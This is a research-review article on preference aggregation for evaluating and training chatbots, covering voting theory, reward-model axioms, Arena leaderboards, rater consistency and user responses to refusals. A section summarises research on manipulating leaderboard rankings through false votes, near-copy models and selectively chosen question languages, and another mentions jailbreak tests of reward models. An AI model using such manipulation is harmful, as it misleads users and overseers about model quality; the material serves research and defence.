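- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.
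- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Pairwise majority voting meets all three conditions but may produce a cycle instead of a ranking. The Borda count always produces a ranking but violates independence, as removing C shows. The theorem doesn't apply to mean ratings, because ratings contain more information than rankings. However, averaging ratings assumes that one person's 70 means the same as another's.

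According to the Stanford slides, the Bradley–Terry formula assumes a kind of independence, because the odds between two answers depend only on the strengths of those two answers. Even if this is true of each rater, it is false of the 100 raters together, so fitting the formula to their combined votes can change the order of A and B when C is added.

### Hidden disagreement

The link between Bradley–Terry and Borda holds well beyond this example. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard preference learning combines judgments across hidden contexts by the Borda count. Hidden context is anything that affects raters' judgments but is not given to the trained model as input, such as the rater's identity, the instructions she followed or a lapse of attention. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and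 a model that can give any score to any answer.

This does no harm if hidden context adds independent random noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every answer's value, because the learned order then matches the order of average benefit. Problems arise when disagreement is concentrated on particular answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for students from low-income families. Suppose that mentioning the grants takes 1 unit of benefit from each of 80 richer students and gives 20 units to each of 20 poorer students. The mention produces a net gain of 320 units, but the students would vote 80 to 20 against it.

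The Borda count ignores how much a person benefits from an answer and counts only the share of other answers that it beats. A person's favourite answer counts the same whether it would change their life or is only slightly better than the rest. This can also be a safeguard. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a rule sensitive to extreme preferences could serve a small group whose preferences are dangerous.

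They also tested a different rule on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. In half of its comparisons, raters chose the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both halves is given no information about which standard applied. The test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. A model trained only on helpfulness did so 52% of the time, a model trained only on harmlessness 4%, and a model trained on both 25%.

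The alternative was to predict a range of scores for each answer and judge the answer by the bottom of its range (the first percentile). This resembles the worst-off rule, since an answer that is excellent by one standard and terrible by the other gets a low score. The two versions tested scored the harmful answer higher 13% and 20% of the time. They predicted which answer raters found more helpful with about 66% accuracy, against 68% for the ordinary model. The improvement on harmful answers came from using the bottom of the range, because without that rule the same two models scored the harmful answer higher 32% and 31% of the time, more often than the ordinary model did.

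### When a fit overrides everyone

Another way to assess a rule is to list axioms, or basic requirements, and check whether the rule can break them. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on two. Pareto optimality, the first of Arrow's conditions, requires the result to rank one answer above another if everyone does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to return a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists and the scoring method can produce it.

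In the example with 100 raters, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, so the second axiom requires the ranking A, B, C. The Bradley–Terry fit violates this axiom because it ranks the answers B, A, C. It does satisfy Pareto optimality, because an answer that everyone ranks above another always collects more Borda points.

A reward model may lose even that guarantee, because it has to calculate its scores from features of the answers. Ge and colleagues proved that with linear reward models, which add up weighted features, Bradley–Terry fitting violates both axioms in some cases, even when every voter supplies a complete ranking and all pairs count equally. The same is true of a broad family of similar fitting methods.

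The proof uses three answers, a, b and c, and a near-copy of each. Most voters rank them a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and the rest rank them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. Everyone prefers c′ to c. But the differences between a, b and c are large, while those between an answer and its copy are tiny. Fitting therefore sets the weights to suit the large differences, and those weights happen to give c a higher score than c′.

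Rules that count only which side wins each pair can satisfy majority consistency, but with linear scores they all violate Pareto optimality in some cases. Ge and colleagues found a rule that meets both axioms by building on the Copeland score, the number of rivals an option beats by majority vote. Their rule considers only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that contradict no unanimous preference. It keeps those whose first-place option has the highest Copeland score, then narrows them by second place in the same way, and so on. Under this rule, however, two groups of voters may separately produce the same ranking yet produce a different one when the evaluator pools their votes.

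It is unclear how much these failures matter in practice. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform existing training methods. One of them, Micha (2025), went further in a short summary under the same title, suggesting that it may be time to reconsider which algorithms developers use when preferences are diverse. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) has since proposed a method that breaks the two axioms less often than a linear Bradley–Terry fit, on both real and synthetic preferences. Running it efficiently on large numbers of answers remains an open problem.

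Voting theory also applies less neatly to training than to leaderboards. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) repeats an observation by Dai and Fleisig that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can write an unlimited number of answers and changes as new data arrive. A leaderboard has a fixed list of models at any given time and gives each one its own unconstrained score, so the simple Borda results apply to it almost directly.

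### How much average benefit a rule can lose

Axioms show that a rule can go wrong but not how badly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by a rule's distortion:

distortion = best achievable average benefit / average benefit of what the rule chooses

Distortion measures a rule's worst case over all possible populations. Each person's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and each person votes according to her own Bradley–Terry model, with decisiveness η as in the previous section. A distortion of 5 means that, for some population, the rule delivers a fifth of the benefit it could have delivered.

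Some loss is unavoidable, and for large η it amounts to a distortion of about η/2. For example, suppose η is 10 and 1% of people gain a full unit from answer a and nothing from any other answer. The remaining 99% gain nothing from a and about 0.002 units from each of the others. People then split 50–50 on every pair of answers, so no rule can identify a from single comparisons, even though a provides five times the average benefit of any other answer.

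Gölz and colleagues prove that a rule called maximal lotteries keeps distortion to this unavoidable minimum. It picks an answer at random, with probabilities chosen so that no rival would win more than half the votes against the pick on average. When there is a Condorcet winner, the rule always picks it, so it would choose A in the example. In the three-way cycle, it gives each answer a one-third chance.

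The Borda count does worse than maximal lotteries. Its distortion is at least about η when η is large, and at most the square of the figure for maximal lotteries. With η at 20, distortion is 10 for maximal lotteries and between roughly 20 and 100 for Borda. The proofs suggest this is because maximal lotteries wins at least half the votes, on average, in a direct comparison with any answer, including the best one. Borda compares two answers only by how each performs against the whole field, and the curve that turns benefits into votes distorts both results.

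Gölz and colleagues apply the result to Arena, where the top-ranked model could in principle be about η times less useful to the average user than another model on the list. This worst case uses an artificial population, and nobody knows η for Arena's voters or how much they benefit from each model, so the result does not show how far off the actual ranking is. They also prove that the loss can be unlimited when the choice of one model in a pair affects the choice of the other, and note that Arena favours new and highly ranked models. But their calculation weights every vote equally, so it omits Arena's correction for how often each pair is compared.

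Developers usually limit how far training may move a model from its starting version. Under such a limit, the worst-case loss from a Bradley–Terry reward model can grow exponentially with η. A single set of scores cannot fit all the votes of a divided public, so the fit is less accurate on pairs that raters seldom compared, and the limit may restrict the developer's choice to those answers. Nash learning from human feedback, a training method based on maximal lotteries, keeps its guarantee under the limit.

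### How averaging treats a minority

An evaluator can estimate each person's priorities and average them instead of combining votes. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu et al., 2017) does this with data from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each session presented 13 dilemmas, and the dataset contained about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million people. The method estimates how much weight each person gives to features of the outcomes, such as the victims' ages, then averages the weights across people.

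Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked how this treats a minority. They imagined two groups, each with identical members, and drew each group's weights as an arrow of length 1. The wider the angle between the arrows, the more dilemmas the groups dispute. If the minority makes up a share α of the population, the combined arrow points in the direction of

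α × (minority's arrow) + (1 − α) × (majority's arrow)

The share of disputes the minority wins equals the angle between the combined arrow and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. The formula gives the following results for a 30% minority.

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas in dispute | Disputes the 30% minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
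| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |
| 170° | 94% | 4.3% |

The minority always has less influence than its share, and its influence is smallest when it disagrees most with the majority. Only the direction of the combined arrow affects decisions, and when the two groups' arrows point in nearly opposite directions, most of the minority's arrow shortens the majority's without turning it.

These figures are for groups that report their preferences honestly. If the groups are at right angles, the majority can report an arrow tilted about 25° further from the minority than its true one. The average then matches the majority's true preferences exactly, and the majority wins every dispute. Feffer and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the two sides' reports are stable, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its own. For a 30% minority, a stable pair of reports exists only if the angle between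 the groups is below about 155°.

The model is deliberately simple. Members of real groups disagree with each other, and someone answering 13 dilemmas on a website rarely knows what everyone else wants. The results for honest voters therefore seem more relevant to ordinary surveys, while the results for strategic voters apply to organised campaigns. Feffer and colleagues argue that individuals could reach the same outcome without coordinating, but only if they know the size of each group and the direction of the average.

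The alternatives they consider also have drawbacks. Taking the median of each weight separately removes an individual's incentive to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Random dictatorship picks one participant at random and follows that person's weights. Under this rule, a 30% minority wins 30% of the disputes and nobody has a reason to lie, but critics object that it leaves too much to chance. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Feffer (2023) also questions the dilemmas, since a real car might be able to warn the pedestrians or use an emergency brake.

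### Manipulating the ranking

The Borda count is easy to manipulate. In the original example, the 55 raters who prefer A can make A win by falsely voting for C over B. Each false vote takes a point from B and gives it to C, so if 36 of them lie, B drops from 145 points to 109 and A wins with 110.

A's supporters could also add a candidate instead of changing their votes. Suppose they enter D, which gives the same advice as A in clumsier words. The 55 now rank the answers A, D, B, C and the 45 rank them B, C, A, D. A gets 210 Borda points and B gets 190, so adding a slightly worse copy of A moves A into first place.

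Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested whether such tricks work on a Bradley–Terry leaderboard. They added manipulated data to a public Arena dataset of more than 100,000 votes on 55 models and recalculated the ranking. They also tried a method specific to chatbots, in which the manipulator votes honestly but asks questions only in a language that the favoured model handles unusually well.

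| Method | What the manipulator adds | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Voting, with the ranking recalculated for each vote | Up to 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Voting for the favoured model or, in its absence, the weaker one | Up to 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Entering extra models | Up to 10 copies of an existing model, with its results | 15 places |
| Choosing the language of the questions | Up to 10,000 votes | 15 places |
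| Extra models and choice of language together | Both of the above | 45 places |

Entering extra models raised one model from 19th place to 4th, but most rose between one and seven places. The combined method moved only nine models by more than ten places, so the rise of 45 is exceptional. Models just below a cluster of closely ranked others were the easiest to move. Adding as few as 500 questions in a chosen language was enough to raise some models, and questions in Hungarian raised Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th.

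Dishonest voting requires the manipulator to know which models wrote the two anonymous answers. For models with public weights, Fleisig and colleagues checked which model was most likely to have produced the text and were right more than 80% of the time. For models available only through a company's service, they compared the answer with a new one from each candidate and were right about 40% to 50% of the time. The other two methods do not require identifying the models.

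For ethical reasons, the researchers did not manipulate votes on the live site. In their dataset, raising a model two or three places took manipulated votes equal to just under 2% of the total. They found that the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the total, so the same rise on Arena's main text ranking, which has more than five million votes, would take about 100,000. Arena also filters suspicious votes. Its smaller rankings, such as those for code and search, have about as many votes as the test data and are more vulnerable to manipulation.

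Irrelevant models can affect a ranking without any manipulation. When Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models from the data, the order of the remaining models changed by up to four places. Removing the same number of votes at random reproduced only part of this change.

Their proposed defence gives more weight to wins by models that do well overall. It reduced the largest rise produced by adding models from 15 places to 8, although the average possible rise increased slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) mentions another approach, from a 2025 study, which reweights the Bradley–Terry fit so that adding near-identical options has less effect. A leaderboard could counter selective questioning by sorting questions into groups and giving each group equal weight, though the operator would then have to decide how much Hungarian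 should count.

### One ranking or several

Despite these problems, there is a good case for a single ranking. A company that can afford only one model needs to know which is best overall. A single ranking uses all the votes, so its margins of error are smaller than those of a ranking for one group. Nobody has to define the groups. Where disagreement is mostly noise of the kind Siththaranjan and colleagues describe, the ranking reflects average benefit.

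Even a single ranking requires choosing how much each rater's votes count. If each of the 45 raters who prefer B voted twice as often as the others, B would win 62% of the votes against A, even though most raters prefer A. The Stanford slides recommend giving people or groups equal weight so that the most active don't dominate, even though this makes the scores less precise.

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, argue for separate rankings. They analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages and found that the overall ranking hid large differences between language groups. Grok-4 was among the top five overall but last in votes on conversations in Afro-Asiatic languages. They count a vote as covered if a ranking gives the model that won a high enough probability of winning. At the same threshold, the overall ranking covered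 21% of votes, while a set of five rankings covered more than 96%.

The second figure overstates the advantage. A vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicts it, and since a vote has only two possible winners, one ranking with very large gaps and its exact reverse would together cover every vote. A stricter test would choose the ranking beforehand based on the voter's language and predict votes that were not used to fit the rankings. Moondra and colleagues offer better evidence by showing that rankings fitted to votes from one language or language family separated the models much more sharply than rankings fitted to random groups of votes. This suggests real agreement within languages.

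Haghtalab and colleagues keep a single ranking but require it to be locally stable. For any model outside the top k, at most 1/k of users may prefer it to all of the top k. In the six-chatbot example from the previous section, 40% of the first population prefer f to all of a, b and c. This exceeds the 33% limit for a top three, so a ranking with a, b and c at the top is unstable.

Their method builds the list in rounds. It samples users and finds a small set of models that serves many of them well. It then sets aside the satisfied users, finds another set of models for the rest, and repeats. To make a full ranking, one version builds lists of increasing length and joins them together. Another adds one model at a time, choosing each for the users who are still dissatisfied. The method has to choose the pairs for each user as it goes.

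Because of this, Haghtalab and colleagues could not run the method on Arena's recorded votes, so they used the votes to build a simulation. They took the top 20 models and the 20 largest question categories, fitted a ranking to each category, and generated users whose preferences varied around those rankings. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the Bradley–Terry top four and top five were both unstable. With more variation, only the top five was unstable, and with much more, none of the lists were. Both versions of the new method were stable at every level of variation.

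The simulation shows that a Bradley–Terry ranking can fail the standard under realistic differences between categories, but it does not measure how many real users Arena leaves out. The proven guarantee is also far weaker than the simulated results. For the version that joins lists together, the guarantee allows slightly more than 64/k of users to prefer a model outside the first k to all of those k, so it rules out nothing when k is 64 or less.

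Proportional rules go further by giving each group influence in proportion to its size. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* applies the idea to a single chatbot by letting it give different answers with different probabilities. It points out that if 50.1% of people prefer one answer and 49.9% another, both Borda and maximal lotteries choose the first every time, and a tiny shift in opinion reverses the outcome. Its method keeps each answer's probability at or above some fraction of the share of people who like that answer best, and limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. Pairwise votes generally do not reveal those shares, but they do in the example with 100 raters. An answer cannot be the first choice of more raters than its lowest pairwise vote total, which is 55 for A, 45 for B and 0 for C. These limits add up to 100, so they must be the true shares.

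Proportionality suits a leaderboard better than it suits a single chatbot's moral advice. Readers can each choose a different model from the top of a leaderboard, so a large minority can get what it wants without taking anything from the majority. A chatbot that followed the 100 raters in strict proportion would tell 55 of every 100 people who asked the same question to report their friend and the other 45 to talk to him first.

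## Repeated-question studies of whether ratings are stable

Every aggregation rule depends on raters' judgments being stable, so that the 55 raters who want the friend reported would say the same next week. Checking this requires asking the same person the same question again, which most surveys of moral preferences for AI never do.

### Answers without settled opinions

In the late 1950s, interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions at intervals of about two years. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that, on a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone answered at random. If everyone either held a firm opinion or answered at random, about 30% held a firm opinion, because half of the other 70% would have taken the same side twice by chance. Converse also found that people's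 first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers predicted their third. If people had been gradually changing their minds, answers given closer together would have agreed more.

Converse used the term "non-attitudes" for answers from people who hold no opinion on the question. The biographical article *Philip Converse* dates the term to a 1970 essay.

People can also form a preference while answering, based on whatever the question draws their attention to. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) describes an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. One bet had an 11-in-12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1-in-12 chance of losing 24. The other had a 2-in-12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10-in-12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average.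 Of the people who chose the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one.

Slovic favours the explanation that naming a price draws attention to the sums of money, while choosing draws attention to the odds. When the prizes were cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of cash, preference reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Economists tried hard to eliminate the effect and finally succeeded in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Chatbot raters usually face none of these conditions, so the same rater could prefer one answer in a comparison but give the other a higher rating.

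Raters may also hold firm opinions but understand the question differently. A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in everyone who answers it. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. These raters could disagree about which answer to the question about the expense claims is more helpful without disagreeing about values.

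### Two scores from one rater

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many of the ratings used to train AI systems do not reflect genuine preferences. To test this, they searched two existing datasets for raters who had scored nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers during conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 raters scored how harmful user requests were on a scale from 0 to 100.

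The researchers used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then calculated how similar two lists were, with 1 as the maximum. They counted two prompts as similar if their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or at least 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody saw the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores.

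| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same rater | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's own share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average gap between the two scores | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

Neither headline percentage shows how often raters contradicted themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical answers from the chatbot, and a rater may reasonably score different answers differently. The share of inconsistent pairs also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. In an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold on a pool of 43,933 pairs, 55% are inconsistent.

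The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In four pairs, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In one of these, the first prompt asked how a school records grades and the second asked what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. By the definitions in the appendix, raters scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases. These cases count towards the 240 inconsistencies, even though the raters agreed with the researchers about which prompt was worse.

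The other three pairs are a better test, because the researchers judged the two prompts in each pair equivalent. Of 281 pairs of scores, 71% differed by at most 15 points, 12% by 16 to 30 points, and 17% by more than 30. The largest difference was between two requests for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One rater gave 100 to the version about overriding boron controls and ignoring alarms, and 0 to the version about maximising power while suppressing automatic shutdown. The second version may sound more like engineering, and raters as a group scored it 15 points lower.

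PRISM also contained exact repeats, in which a rater scored the same answer from the same chatbot to the same prompt more than once. The researchers found 44 pairs of scores at least 15 points apart and sorted them by what they thought had gone wrong.

| Researchers' label | Pairs | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
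| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that a leader of an insurrection is not a good person | 63 and 85 |

The neutral reply about Kanye West could seem balanced or evasive, so the rater may have judged it by a different standard each time. The rater gave a score of 47 to a reply that repeated the question, which suggests that they had not read the reply.

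These 44 pairs cannot show how often raters are inconsistent, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The researchers also relied on their own interpretation to label the pairs. They called a pair a non-attitude largely when they could not think of a preference someone might hold about such content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 pairs of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges got that label. A careless rater could have produced the same scores. Only four of the 44 pairs concerned ethical, political or moral content, and none got the label. The exact repeats therefore provide little evidence about whether moral judgments are stable.

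### Dropping the least consistent raters

Inconsistency matters more if it changes the overall verdict. To find out whether it does, Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme / expected variance in random sets of her scores of the same size

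A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. According to the paper, for 18.6% of prompts, dropping the inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether the request is harmful.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the ratio does not use repeated answers. A rater who gives 90 to every prompt about cruelty to animals gets a low ratio, while one who gives 20 to a veterinary question and 95 to a request for graphic abuse gets a higher ratio, though she may only be more discerning.

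The simulation behind the result also drew only five raters at a time and counted a request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. With so few raters, close verdicts can easily flip by chance. In the appendix, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, but 11 also flipped when only the less consistent half did. Some of the flips may therefore have little to do with consistency.

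Removing these raters would also remove the votes of people with more permissive standards, which would make the verdicts stricter. An evaluator who removed them to improve data quality would need some reason to think the stricter verdicts were better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve reward models.

### Who should get the kidney?

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers repeated six pairs in every session, shuffling the patients' positions and the order of their details to make the pairs harder to recognise.

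For each repeated pair, the researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched their more frequent choice. This share is at least 50% even for someone who answers at random. In the larger of the two studies, which analysed 52 people, stability was at least 99% on the three easy pairs and between 86% and 88% on the three controversial ones. Only five people never changed an answer.

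In one controversial pair, the first patient was underweight, would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. The second was obese, would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependents. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time. Stability was 86%, which implies that two answers from the same person to this question would differ about a fifth of the time.

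In a later, larger study with a similar design, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the organ. They again repeated six pairs, twice in each session. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, they analysed the 404 who completed at least three of the five sessions. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, according to the extended version (2025).

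People changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. Their answers were most stable when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. These figures exclude two thirds of the people who passed the checks, because they completed fewer than three sessions. Those people may have been less consistent than the ones who stayed.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to see whether their way of deciding had changed. Agreement between the models was slightly lower the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12). This is limited evidence that people changed how they decide, because a fitted model can change when the person does not. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) cite interviews about kidney allocation in which 10 of 20 people used thresholds or other rules that a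 simple weighted sum cannot represent. They prove that fitting the wrong kind of model can reverse which criterion seems to matter more.

Boerstler and colleagues included a control for this problem. They generated answers from a fixed rule, then fitted a separate model to each session's answers. In the larger study, these models agreed on only 89% of all possible pairs of patients. For real people, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80%, and models of different people agreed on 73%. The fitting could therefore account for more than half of the apparent change within a person.

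Instability makes people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues compared the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both less stable with the 147 for whom both were more stable. Neural networks trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices, the difference was 5 points. In three of four tests, errors for the unstable group also grew with the number of questions since training.

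A better predictor would not remove all of the error in predicting a rater's answers. If someone randomly departs from her usual answer a fifth of the time, even a system that always predicts her usual answer will be wrong a fifth of the time. An evaluator who ignores this may mistake the rater's inconsistency for a fault in the system.

### Carelessness, noise and changes of mind

Inattention is the simplest explanation for changed answers. It fits the greeting scored 10, 50 and 100, but not the kidney studies, or at least only poorly. Careless people should also have changed their answers on the easy pairs, where stability was at least 99%. On the controversial pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, people took a median of 8 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 6 seconds when they didn't. They also had to confirm each choice, and went back to change it less than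 2% of the time. The best predictor of instability was how close the two patients were by the person's own apparent priorities.

Some of the instability may come from indifference. A person who thinks two patients have equally strong claims can pick a different one each day without changing her principles. Boerstler and colleagues accept this, but note that the outcome still matters to the patients.

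If the changes are random, averaging over many raters helps. For example, if 40% of raters have no opinion and choose at random, and 70% of the rest prefer answer A to answer B, A wins 62% of the vote instead of 70%. A still ranks above B, but its lead shrinks from 147 Elo points to 85. If raters guess more often on moral questions than on practical ones, the moral questions will also have less influence on a model's overall score.

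Averaging cancels out errors that vary randomly between raters, but not errors that many raters share. In one of the equivalent PluriHarms pairs, both versions asked how a security expert would take an app apart to find its weaknesses. More than a fifth of raters gave the two versions scores over 30 points apart, but the group averages differed by only one point because the shifts cancelled out. In the reactor pair, the averages differed by 15 points. Adding raters would make the estimate of that difference more precise but would not remove the difference.

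The main reply to Converse has used a different kind of averaging. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) argue in *The Strength of Issues* that much of the instability in political surveys comes from errors in single questions. When they averaged each person's answers to many questions on one broad issue, they found well-structured, stable preferences. They report that stability rises with the number of questions and can approach that of party identification.

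A standard formula shows why. If answers to different questions about the same value have a correlation of ρ, the average of k answers has a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, the average of ten answers has a reliability of 0.81. Averaging can therefore help measure a rater's values, but it requires many answers from each person to questions about the same value. This rules it out for an evaluation that collects one vote from each of a million people.

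Statisticians can build a richer noise model, for example by adding terms for each rater's reliability or each question's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could fit the inconsistencies. They object that a single noise term doesn't distinguish meaningless answers, which an evaluator should discard, from answers that are meaningful only under a particular wording, which call for a better question. Lauderdale and co-authors use repeated data to divide the variation in survey answers into a part predictable from a person's other views, a stable part peculiar to the person, and an unstable part. The unstable part still combines measurement error with non-attitudes.

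A changed answer may reflect moral learning. Someone who has judged 200 pairs of patients may have worked out what she thinks. In Keswani and colleagues' study, people who answered the repeated questions more consistently came to rely more on the feature they considered most important. They could have been refining their principles, or tired and looking for a shortcut. The researchers say that it is impossible to tell which from choices alone, and call for data on people's reasons.

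Converse's comparison of interviews helps distinguish random answers from lasting changes of mind, because lasting changes should reduce agreement between sessions that are further apart, while random answers should not. The correlation of −0.12 suggests some lasting change, but it is small, and growing fatigue would produce the same pattern. Over two weeks, most of the instability seems to come from wavering between closely matched options.

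Stable answers are not necessarily good evidence of values. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, the people with the most stable answers made choices that least matched their own accounts of how much each feature mattered. They said they had considered several features, but their choices depended on few. This difference between groups was only borderline significant, and it did not appear in two other comparisons of people's accounts with their choices.

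### Building checks into an evaluation

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, in a later session if possible, and otherwise with at least 20 other items in between. This is cheap. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that is too few to judge individuals fairly. A rater who agrees with herself 80% of the time would often score from 60% to 95% on 20 repeats. Pooling the repeats across all raters gives a much more precise estimate of self-agreement for the whole dataset.

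An evaluator interested in moral learning should repeat questions both within a session and weeks apart. People rarely revise their principles in 20 minutes, so differences between a person's answers within a session give an estimate of noise. Any additional differences after several weeks may reflect a real change. Choices alone don't reveal people's reasons, so the evaluator should also show people both of their answers and ask which they stand by and why.

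Rewording a question tests whether raters respond to its substance. The two versions must mean the same thing. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" are not a valid pair, because the second adds a requirement. Giving each version to a different random half of the raters shows whether the wording changes the average rating, and requires no extra ratings. Detecting individual shifts that cancel out in the average, as in the security pair, requires showing the same person both versions on different days.

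Swapping the order of two answers reveals raters who always choose the one on the left. If the evaluator only randomises the order, these raters' votes split evenly between the answers, which makes the answers look closer than they are. The evaluator can estimate how many votes are of this kind by showing some raters the same pair in both orders.

None of these checks detects a failure of measurement invariance, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will pass them all. To find differences in interpretation, an evaluator can interview raters about what they took the word to mean, or match raters from different groups who score most items alike and look for items the groups score differently. It may be simpler to replace "helpful" with separate questions about whether the answer is informative, supportive and practical.

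The evidence is mixed on whether offering a "no opinion" option remedies non-attitudes. A similar option worked well for Flanigan and Si's simulated raters. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick et al., 2002) analysed nine experiments with real people in three household surveys. The option attracted mostly people with less education, people who put little effort into answering, and people who had reached the later questions. Leaving it out did not make answers less consistent over time, so some of those who chose it probably had opinions to report. An evaluator could offer the option to a random half of the raters and use repeated questions to test whether the answers they do give are more stable than those of the other half.

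## Votes on public leaderboards: refusals, political disputes and flattery

Arena votes have almost none of these checks. A voter usually judges an exchange once, and nobody asks for her reasons. But Arena has millions of votes that people cast while using chatbots for their own purposes. Some of these votes involve values, because a model refused a request, took a side in a political dispute or flattered the voter. Researchers have picked out such votes and counted which answers won.

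### When the chatbot refuses

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, started with 57,477 Arena conversations and kept the 49,938 in which the voter sent a single message. He then sorted the answers into five types. In an ethical refusal, the model declines the task for legal, moral or safety reasons. In a technical refusal, it declines because it lacks the information or ability, for example when someone asks for today's gold price. In a disclaimer, it mentions one of these concerns but still attempts the task.

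| Type of answer | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Won when paired with a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Refusals tend to be short, and some models refuse more than others, so Pasch also estimated the effect of refusing while controlling for answer length and model. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal by 21.

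Pasch used an automatic classifier to sort almost 100,000 answers. To build it, he searched for conversations containing phrases such as "I cannot", labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on most of them. It correctly labelled 88% of the hand-labelled answers he had held back. GPT-4-turbo's independent labels for the same 3,500 answers matched his moderately well (a kappa of 0.67). Pasch reviewed 50 of the disagreements and upheld his own label in 49, though a review by a second person would have been more convincing. The classifier's mistakes are unlikely to have created the penalty, because normal answers misclassified as refusals would have raised the refusals' win rate and made the penalty look smaller.

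Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 percentage points higher, and those closer in content to the request won slightly more often. Pasch plausibly recommends giving reasons and offering alternatives, but he measured only the refusals' length and similarity to the request, not whether they contained reasons.

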